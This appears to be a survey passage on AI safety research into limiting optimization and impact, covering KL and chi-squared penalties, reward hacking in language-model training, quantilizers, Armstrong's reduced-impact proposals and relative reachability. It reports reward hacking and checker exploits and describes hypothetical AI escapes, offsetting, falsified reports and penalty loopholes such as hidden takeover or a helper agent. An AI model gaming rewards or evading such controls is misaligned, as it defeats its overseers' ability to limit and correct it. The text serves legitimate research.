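A small change in an agent's actions can also greatly change its surroundings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for people with diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalizes differences in how often the two policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action.

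They assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. For any policy π that visits only places the reference policy sometimes visits, they prove

G ≥ (1/r) · [Ĝ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

G is the gain in true reward over the reference policy and Ĝ is the gain in proxy reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the ratio of how often π visits a place to how often the reference policy does, averaged over π's visits, minus 1. A proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees some true gain if χ² is below about 5.3 when r = 0.9, or below about 1.3 when r = 0.5.

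Chi-squared divergence is much stricter than KL divergence about rare events. When a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. It also blocks the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* if the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. Kosoy's quantilal control uses a similar measure, but it takes the largest ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies instead of an average.

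The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) across five random seeds in each of five tests. For chatbots, visits and responses are equivalent, so the last column gives the result of a chi-squared penalty on responses.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
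| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every system exploited its proxy. In traffic control, for example, self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance so that the average speed on the motorway would rise. The KL penalty prevented the worst results, but in two of the tasks it improved little or not at all on the reference policy. The state-based penalty helped most with insulin, where the score came close to the −43.4 of a system trained on the true reward. For chatbots, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers would not normally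 know.

The method comes closer to an impact limit than the usual KL penalty does, because its penalty depends on where the agent's actions lead. But its baseline is still ordinary behaviour rather than a world in which the agent does nothing. In the disk-space example, administrators delete the backups 19% of the time, so the state without backups is fairly ordinary and the penalty for reaching it is modest. The penalty could be far larger for a state that is harmless but unusual.

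Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and states to matter more as language models begin to use tools over many steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework, but researchers who publish recipes for training language models have mostly debated whether to keep a KL penalty at all.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

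Since early 2025, much research on language models has used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program might check the final answer to a maths or coding problem and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, uses a similar rule, partly because learned reward models are easy to exploit. It drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

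Many other projects also left out the KL penalty. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these include Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still reported good results. When Skywork-OR1's developers compared both options, the penalty kept the model so close to the reference policy that its score on a maths competition stopped improving, so they removed it. *TACLer* (2026) and *Learning When to Think* (2026) also train without it, the latter so that the model can try behaviour that the original model rarely shows. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because two copies of the model didn't fit in the memory of the two processors available.

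Other papers found that training needed the KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a penalty with a strength of only 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) reports that a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first but later lost some of its reasoning ability, and did worse on general tests throughout. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a modified penalty that separates how often the model is right from how it divides probability among right answers.

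A third group keeps the penalty but moves the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, since the penalty would otherwise dominate and stop further learning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same to keep changes gradual. Moving the reference limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from the original model. If each period makes some behaviour ten times as likely, five periods can make it 100,000 times as likely.

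The reasons in these papers mostly concern stability, exploration, memory and lost abilities, and less often protection against a wrong reward. *Scaling Up RL* says the penalty reduces overfitting to "spurious reward signals", and *SAGE* (2026) warns that weakening it often leads to reward hacking or less accurate first answers. These are published recipes, many for open models, and they don't establish what the largest developers do in private training runs.

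Checking answers makes the KL penalty less necessary in one way, because the reward can't exceed 1 and the heavy-tailed errors of *Catastrophic Goodhart* are therefore impossible. But a wrong answer that fools the checker also gets a reward of 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that under the ideal KL-penalized policy, equally rewarded answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy, whatever the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy answers a problem correctly 10% of the time and exploits the checker 1% of the time, exploits therefore make up one in eleven accepted answers both before and after training, though their overall frequency can rise from 1% to about 9%.

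This also caps how much more likely the ideal policy can make any answer. If the reference policy passes the check with probability p, no answer becomes more than 1/p times as likely, even under a very weak penalty. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy becomes a quantilizer whose top fraction consists of all the answers that pass. The cap is tight for easy problems but loose for hard ones, where p is tiny.

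Without the penalty, a model that always answers correctly and one that always exploits the checker both score 1, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Which one results depends on the path training takes. Even with a penalty, real training doesn't follow the ideal exactly. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), which uses the standard objective, notes that models lose variety among correct answers even though nothing in that objective rewards the loss. *Wrong the Same Way* finds that training can both suppress and amplify exploits because one model learns from many prompts together.

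### Later links to quantilizers

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) drew the most direct link between best-of-n sampling and quantilizers. It describes a naive way to build a quantilizer by sampling several times from a model of human behaviour and returning the top output. Jermyn doubted that this would help much, because the best of 1,000 samples represents only about ten bits of selection, and rarer samples are more likely to include something unlike a trustworthy human, such as the model's imitation of a deceptive AI. Language-model researchers were already using best-of-n sampling by then, so he drew the link after the fact.

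In the same year, Gao and colleagues cited Taylor's paper in a list of general approaches to reducing over-optimization. They knew of quantilizers, but they took neither their formulas nor their experimental design from the paper, and they introduced the problem through Goodhart's law and existing practice with reward models. This connection to quantilizers was therefore also drawn afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues most clearly link the KL penalty to quantilization, which they called "a closely related approach" in 2024, citing Taylor and Carey. Ziegler and colleagues had credited the penalty to Jaques five years earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers, mild optimization and Alexander Turner's work on impact penalties as alternative ways to avoid reward hacking. Their own penalty follows from their theorem about correlated rewards, so its link to both early lines was also drawn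 afterwards, even though it resembles Kosoy's method. *Catastrophic Goodhart* compares selection above a threshold to a satisficer in a footnote and doesn't cite Taylor, so its relation to quantilizers is only a resemblance.

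## Armstrong's reduced-impact proposals, 2012 to 2017

Stuart Armstrong turned to limiting impact after giving up on limiting optimization. In a 2012 LessWrong post, he called a satisficer the most obvious way to build an AI with reduced impact. But he thought this was unlikely to work, since he had argued a year earlier that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. He proposed instead to keep the maximizer and change what it maximizes.

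*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, his later paper with Levinstein, gives examples of how ordinary goals become dangerous. A weak AI that has to filter spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could do the job by shutting down the internet. If its task is to cure one person's cancer, it could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Designers could add exceptions to the goal, but the more the AI can do, the more exceptions they have to think of. Armstrong hoped that a single penalty on impact would make even such goals safe. The AI in the paper maximizes

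U = u − μR

This is the penalty formula from the disk-space example, with u for the goal and R for the impact. The goal has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, which stops the AI from accepting a huge penalty in return for an even bigger gain. In the 2012 post, for example, the AI gains nothing from paperclips beyond the first thousand.

### Worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong based his definition of R on what makes a superintelligent AI dangerous, which is that its goal matters more to the future than anything else. If that goal is to cover the world in smiley faces, it hardly matters who becomes the next US president. If an AI has little impact, the future should look much the same whether or not anyone switched it on.

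The AI therefore has to estimate what would happen without it, and Armstrong makes this question precise with a random switch. The signal that turns on the AI travels through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X that it doesn't. Both are ordinary physical events, so the AI can forecast what follows from each.

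Comparing the two forecasts in full detail doesn't work, because a completely described world either contains the running AI or doesn't, and so is impossible under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore reject the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which would be infinite here. Developers now use the same measure to keep language models near a reference policy.

One remedy is to describe each world by a long list of variables. The paper's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a list of values for all the variables, the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

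R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein think that restraining a superintelligence would take millions or billions of variables, enough that it could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The variables can be defined roughly. For example, the stock exchange figures could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a certain wire, even in worlds that have no stock exchange.

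As written, the formula can miss a catastrophe. Suppose one variable records whether humanity survives, and 30 others record yes-or-no answers as unpredictable as coin tosses. Without the AI, humanity survives, and each of the roughly one billion combinations of the other answers has a probability of about one in a billion. With the AI, everyone dies, but the other answers stay unpredictable. No complete list of answers changes in probability by more than one in a billion, so R is almost zero. Adding up the sizes of these changes over all lists, which is closer to what Armstrong suggested in 2012, gives 2, the highest possible value.

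Another version of the penalty measures how much it matters to know that the AI is on. The designers collect a large set of utility functions, which should include roughly everything people might care about, and a large set of facts about the world. The penalty is then

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where u′ is any of the utility functions and S any selection of the facts. If learning X hardly changes the expected value of anything on the list, the AI has little impact. A variant from 2012 looks at which facts are important. In a normal year, the name of the next president matters more than whether some pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI were planning to take over the world, the second fact would matter more, so a shift in relative importance would be a warning.

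### A paperclip in an exploding box

Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) tests the approach on a deliberately unrealistic case. A "master" AI can only write the program for a "disciple" AI, which sits in a box with plenty of machinery. After 30 minutes, a random process decides, with equal odds, whether the disciple receives the program. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. A chaotic cloud of antimatter around the box blurs any small traces, though Armstrong assumes that the disciple could escape. The penalty compares forecasts of the world from the two-hour mark onwards.

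The master has three main options. A disciple that does nothing yields no utility and no penalty. A disciple that builds one paperclip yields almost full utility and almost no penalty. A disciple that takes over the universe to protect its paperclip yields very slightly more utility, but the penalty should be enormous. The master therefore chooses the disciple that builds one paperclip and stops there. If the master can predict more than its designers expected, even building one paperclip carries a penalty, and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong counts this as a safety feature because the design fails by becoming useless.

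A commenter objected that the disciple might build the paperclip and then secretly take over the universe. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on what the AI can detect, not on what humans notice, and a secret takeover differs from inaction as much as an open one does in the AI's own forecasts. The commenter answered that the AI would accept a detectable difference if the formula assigned it a small enough penalty. The size of that penalty depends on how the formula adds up differences between worlds, which the post does not specify.

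### No back channels

The explosion also destroys the paperclip, so the 2013 box produces nothing useful. In November 2013, Armstrong proposed a design without the bomb in the post *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*. In the post's example, a comet is approaching Earth, and governments have built a laser on the moon that could vaporize it. They ask an AI for the coordinates. The AI should supply them, switch itself off and do nothing else, although nobody is confining it.

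The penalty in this design rests on detection. Imagine an ideal observer who has noisy data on every particle in a slice of the universe 50 years from now. If even this observer can't tell whether the AI was ever on, its impact was surely small. With S for the data and B for background knowledge, the AI tries to keep down its own estimate of the expected ratio

E[P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)]

Suppose the only possible trace is a scratch on the floor, which has a probability of 50% if the AI was on and 1% otherwise. The ratio is 50 if there is a scratch and about 0.5 if there isn't, so its expected value when the AI is on is about 25. The minimum is 1, when the AI makes no difference to the data. If the AI's estimates are accurate, the expected ratio is one plus the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to penalize unusual states. The two approaches resemble each other in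 this respect, but Laidlaw and colleagues' baseline was ordinary behaviour, not a world without the AI.

The paper's version measures what share of the future data the observer would need before the odds were expected to exceed ten to one. A larger share means the AI is harder to detect, so designers would have to reverse this measure before subtracting it as a penalty.

Saving the Earth would be easy to detect, so Armstrong exempts the AI's message, O, by including it on both sides of the ratio. Given the message, the rest of the future should provide no further evidence that the AI was on. The AI may then change the world only through the coordinates. For the case where the AI was off, the calculation assumes that random movements in a gas typed the same message. A commenter pointed out how unlikely this is. A random one-kilobyte message has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶ of being the right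 one, so the AI might favor a bizarre explanation, such as aliens, and act on a false picture of the world. Short messages reduce the problem, because a particular 20-bit message would come up by chance about once in a million tries.

The penalty does not make the message itself safe. The AI could aim the laser so that a fragment of the comet hits a city. Armstrong accepts this and says he has mainly built an AI with no back channels, rather than one with reduced impact.

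*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* also suggests exempting a result instead of a message. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a share is chosen at random if the AI is off. The designers exempt the later announcement that the chosen share did best, which would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being true under the random choice. The paper calls such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely a good outcome that could have happened without it. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do the same if its base distribution were a random choice of share. Both ideas date from 2015, and the paper doesn't cite Taylor.

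### Two AIs and an asteroid

The paper's other way to get a large effect uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, and needs no exemption. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied both coordinates of the target. A single low-impact AI would refuse to supply them, because saving the planet would change the future enormously.

Alice must give the correct x-coordinate, but her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses, so giving the right x-coordinate has almost no impact. The same applies to Bob and the y-coordinate. Both give correct answers, so the laser hits and the Earth survives. If Alice tried to escape or hid something dangerous in her answer, that would still have a large impact in worlds where Bob is off, so she has a reason not to.

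A commenter extended the trick to yes-or-no questions. One AI answers a second, unimportant question for which humans consider yes and no equally likely. The other says whether the two questions have the same answer. Each reply is useless alone, but together they give the designers the answer they wanted.

The arrangement depends on Alice and Bob not observing each other. If they are robots that can see each other, each has to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and their behaviour becomes undefined. Alice might also build a helper that does nothing if Bob is off and starts a nuclear war if he is on. Her penalty would not count the war, because it is calculated as if Bob were off. The paper aims to rule out such artificial conditions but identifies no easy way to distinguish them from natural ones.

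Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the designers had a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they could use a safe program that only answers mathematical questions. Without one, the AI has to work out the physics, and its "correct x-coordinate" might affect the world through a mechanism the designers hadn't intended. A reader of the LessWrong copy replied that the asteroid was only there to show how two uncoordinated AIs can minimize impact. That is fair, but Kosoy's point would apply to any task in which the AI understands the mechanism better than its designers do.

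### Chaos, offsetting and backups

Every action eventually affects everything, because small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. In the paper's example, an AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, and this decides a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. The AI should make a forecast for each condition and compare them. If both forecasts have the election as a toss-up, the difference is zero.

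This also answers the worry that an AI which disturbs the weather anyway might as well cause a hurricane on purpose, since a planned hurricane is predictable. An AI that released poison without knowing who would die would evade the penalty only if the measure tracked individual victims and left out total deaths. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer. Suppose the AI foresees that its answer to a question will cause a researcher to break up with their partner. It now has a reason to go to great lengths to reunite them. He thought that an AI given a huge penalty over the whole world would use a great deal of power.

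Offsetting is a general form of this problem. An AI that cures cancer could kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. At the extreme, it might spread through the galaxy to keep everything as it would have been without the AI. An exemption for all the consequences of the task would also cover those of pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Exempting only the good consequences would require an account of human values, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

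Armstrong's best defence is that offsetting leaves traces. When a commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and tidy up in the fiftieth, he replied that it would have to recreate the people, their memories and all the art and engineering of those years, and replace the light that had already left the solar system. This argument is convincing if the observer has data on everything, but much weaker if the observer measures only a finite list of variables. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving every measurement on his list almost unchanged.

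Armstrong himself noticed the problem of the backup agent. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Each calculates that the world would be the same without it, so both have an impact of zero, whatever they do together. The paper proposes making each AI indifferent to the other's existence or output. If each AI assumes that the other is off, it counts the full effect of the task. But the same assumption let Alice and Bob deflect the asteroid without any penalty, because it hides effects that need both AIs.

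The penalty also depends on the AI's own forecasts, so an AI that can alter its forecasting program might make the penalty disappear. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that such goals tend to be unstable under self-modification, a problem similar to the one Armstrong raised about satisficers. The weight μ is also hard to set. Designers could start with a very high value and lower it until the AI does something useful, but the AI might stay inactive for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next, without first being useful.

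In an exchange about boxed designs, Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure was doing anything. He suspected that the designs were safe because the AI cares only about the next hour, can send only a few bits, and is blown up afterwards. Paul Christiano, defending one of the designs, replied that the penalty also discourages the AI from breaking out during that hour. He called the penalty a formalization of "stay in the box" and was more doubtful than Armstrong that the approach could do useful work. Armstrong later accepted that his AI differed little, for the moment, from a really well boxed one. He saw an advantage in having the AI design its own box, since a smarter AI would build a better one. This holds only if the penalty is right, because a smarter AI would also be better at finding flaws in the penalty.

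*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015) asks why anyone should build a superintelligence and then restrain it instead of limiting its computing power from the start. It describes reduced impact as a way of limiting the "optimization power" an AI can exert on the world, so at least one reader at the time did not sharply distinguish limiting impact from limiting optimization.

### Entry into machine learning

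None of these designs came with an experiment. The idea of limiting impact reached a wider research community through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five problems that researchers could start to study with existing systems. They thought discussions of superintelligence often lacked precision, so they used a cleaning robot as their example. If the robot's reward covers only moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase in its way. Designers can penalize broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage.

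In their section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues say that Armstrong's 2012 post had informally discussed a version of this problem under the heading "low impact agents". They credit him only with discussing the problem, although one of the methods they suggest is very close to his. A penalty on distance from the initial state would make the robot resist all change, including natural change and other people's actions, so they propose comparing the future with what would happen under a passive policy, for example if the robot stood still. Armstrong's comparison was with a world in which the AI was never turned on. The difference matters if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because it may drop the box if it suddenly does nothing. Later measures differ partly in how they choose this baseline.

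Amodei and colleagues cite Armstrong a few paragraphs before this proposal, and one of the coauthors was Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked in 2012. Armstrong therefore probably influenced their method, but the documented connection is that they took the problem from him.

Their other suggestions owe less to Armstrong. A robot could learn a general penalty for side effects from many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the job is painting or cleaning. Designers could also penalize the ability to cause side effects, so that the robot doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment is a standard measure of this ability. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, while an agent has maximum empowerment if someone writes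 down everything it does. Penalizing empowerment could also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. For a first experiment, they propose a simple simulated room with a block to move and many vases, arranged differently each time.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has no comparable entry for quantilizers. Its section on reward hacking, which concerns wrong objectives, doesn't mention them and uses the phrase "taking quantiles" only for a way of combining several reward functions. The closest it comes to limiting optimization is a cap on reward, which the authors say can prevent unlikely, high-payoff strategies but can't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. They cite Taylor's paper only in a list of MIRI's research near the end, where they describe that work as more philosophical than their own.

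*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated test environments. One task in them is to reach a place without causing irreversible change. Armstrong stayed in touch with the researchers who took up the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites his paper with Levinstein alongside *Concrete Problems* and thanks him for comments on drafts.

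## Relative reachability: penalizing lost options

Armstrong's penalties compare the world with and without the AI, but they leave open which differences should count and by how much. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed counting the options that an agent destroys. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can no longer bring about any situation in which the vase is whole, but a robot that moves a chair can move it back. The researchers took the comparison with an inactive agent from Armstrong and Levinstein, and the emphasis on what an agent can undo from research on robots that must learn without wrecking themselves.

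### Keeping a way back

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions. Most methods for this assume that it can always recover, or more precisely that its environment is ergodic, which means that it can get from any state to any other. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore restricted exploration to policies that keep a way back. Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. With s₀ as the home state, a policy is δ-safe if

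E[P(the robot gets from S_T back to s₀)] ≥ δ

The expectation covers both where the robot might be and what its surroundings might be like, so the definition requires a single return policy that works often enough across all the possibilities. It isn't enough that a route home exists, because a robot that thinks the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right may pick the wrong one.

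Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and tested it on tasks including exploring Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the idea of a guaranteed way back for a rover exploring an unknown map, but used less computation.

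In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to restore the starting conditions. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it, and blocks the action if the estimate falls below a threshold. In a small grid environment, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to step in 78% fewer times. The researchers mainly wanted robots to practise without somebody putting everything back after each attempt.

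This approach is incomplete as a general limit on side effects. Once an agent has made the starting state unreachable, the penalty stops growing, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that the penalty gives it no reason to spare anything else in the kitchen. A strict rule against irreversible actions would prevent the agent from making the omelette at all.

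### Counting the states that an action cuts off

Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how easily the agent can reach every possible state. The reachability of state s from state x is

R(x; s) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to s, the maximum is over all its policies, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. A smaller γ also counts delay. With γ = 0.99, for example, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95. If the agent must first spend 100 steps mending a vase, this falls to 0.35.

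The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states. The 2018 version used the plain sum, and a 2019 revision divided it by |S|. Only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus β times this penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the measure with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. Breaking one vase cuts off the two states in which it is whole, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the other cuts off one more state and raises the penalty to 3/4. A penalty based only on returning to the start would reach its maximum when the first vase broke.

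The penalty grows with the damage, but each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. With ten vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 to the penalty and breaking the tenth adds about 1/1,000. Describing the world in more detail makes the imbalance worse. If each of two vases could stand in any of 99 places or be broken, breaking one would cut off 99% of all states, and breaking the other would add less than 1%. The agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid the first irreversible act but much less reason to avoid later ones. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback. That could correct the imbalance, but it would require someone to supply those values.

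In the disk-space example, deleting the backups would make every state in which the company still has them unreachable. Falsifying the usage report would incur almost no penalty, since the agent could correct the report. Relative reachability thus shares the weakness of the simple impact limit in that example, which also allowed the false report.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change since then, whoever caused it. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

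With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the present state with the one that would exist if it had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent does not interfere. But this baseline can encourage an agent to undo the effects of its own task, a problem called offsetting that Armstrong also faced. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline. If the penalty counts any difference from the baseline, the agent does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

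Relative reachability weakens this incentive because it counts only losses. An agent with a whole vase can still break it, so it has lost no options compared with a world in which the vase is already broken. But with strong discounting, small penalties for the time needed to reach the baseline could add up over a long task and make offsetting worthwhile again.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its most recent step only. Under this baseline, an agent that has rescued the vase gains nothing by putting it back, because the vase is now safe whether or not the agent acts again. Alexander Turner and two colleagues introduced the baseline with attainable utility preservation, a related measure of changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals. The 2019 revision of relative reachability also used it.

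On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent had done nothing at the last step. Designers can catch such effects with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent stayed idle after each action. They then compare the result with a rollout in which the agent had not taken that action.

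*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Krakovna and four DeepMind colleagues, gives an example where even rollouts fail. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent avoids no further penalty by closing the door behind it. An inaction baseline that starts before the door was opened does give the agent a reason to close it.

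The agent should therefore undo some of its effects and leave others alone. The 2020 paper returns to the original inaction baseline, which allows both, and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad cases. The designers would reward the agent for every moment the vase is safe, instead of only for rescuing it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward. A large enough reward for the finished state might also make the agent ignore harm that comes with reaching that state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off.

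*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the result with inaction over the same period. The agent would then close the door on its way out but have no reason to reverse changes made long ago that other people may now rely on. The designers would still have to choose the length of the period, and the penalty would not cover effects that appear after the period ends.

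Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats removes no options, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. A policy of smoothly following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would need a different one for each kind of task. Krakovna's talk slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

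### Five penalties in three gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their reasoning in gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square. In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A route two moves longer pushes it to the side instead. A separate safety score, which the agent never sees, deducts another 10 points if the box ends up in the corner. The longer route gets a safety score of 43, and the shortest gets 35.

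In the two versions of the conveyor belt described above, the agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and nothing for taking the sushi off.

The 2018 paper compares relative reachability (at γ = 1) with two older kinds of penalty. The distance penalty, a simple version of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, adds up the differences in the positions of the agent and the object. The reset penalty depends on how easily the agent can return to the starting state.

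| Penalty | Baseline | Box | Vase on belt | Sushi on belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The reset penalty fails in the Box environment because it is at its maximum on both routes. Whichever way the box moves, the agent and the box can't both return to their starting positions. The distance penalty is also the same for either direction, and it accumulates until the agent puts the box back or reaches the goal, so the agent hurries. With the inaction baseline, the distance penalty produced the offsetting the researchers had predicted, in which the agent rescued the vase and then returned it to the belt.

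Relative reachability achieved the safe score in the Box environment for every β tested between 0.05 and 2. On the sushi belt, it did slightly worse than the distance penalty with the same baseline. The agent sometimes pushed the dish off by accident, and then had no reason to put it back because it could still reach the baseline state.

In 2018 the agent with the reset penalty took the sushi. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a DeepMind blog post about the revised experiments, reports that an agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable left the sushi alone, "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent could never get back to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum, whatever happened to the sushi.

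Krakovna and colleagues designed the conveyor belts to show faults they had already identified in the older penalties, and they computed every penalty with full knowledge of the environment. The experiments therefore show that the measure behaves as intended in simple cases, but they provide little evidence about harder cases its designers had not foreseen.

### From states to future tasks

Averaging over all states quickly becomes impossible. A room with 30 objects, each of which can be whole or broken, has about a billion states, and a full table of reachabilities needs roughly 10¹⁸ entries, one for every pair of states. The agent must also know all the states and be able to simulate what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states, or counting a state as partly reachable if the agent can get to a similar one. An agent that is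 still learning would incur no penalty for cutting off states it has not yet discovered.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* explains that lost options matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and the paper treats all goal states as equally likely.

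Rewarding this ability alone would encourage the agent to take the sushi, since some future task might involve it. To prevent this, the paper imagines a second agent that starts from the baseline state and pursues the same goal. The reward comes only when both have arrived. If the environment is deterministic, so that each action has a single possible outcome, and the goal is n steps from the agent's state and m steps from the baseline state, the value of the task is

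γ^max(n, m)

If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so saving the sushi earns no reward.

The formula gives the same incentives as relative reachability in such an environment. The reachability penalty for this goal is max(γ^m − γ^n, 0), which equals γ^m − γ^max(n, m). The agent can't control γ^m when the baseline starts from the beginning, so lowering the penalty is equivalent to raising the reward. The formula also implies that the agent has no reason to interfere, because the value of a task can never exceed γ^m, and the agent already gets γ^m for every goal if it follows the baseline policy.

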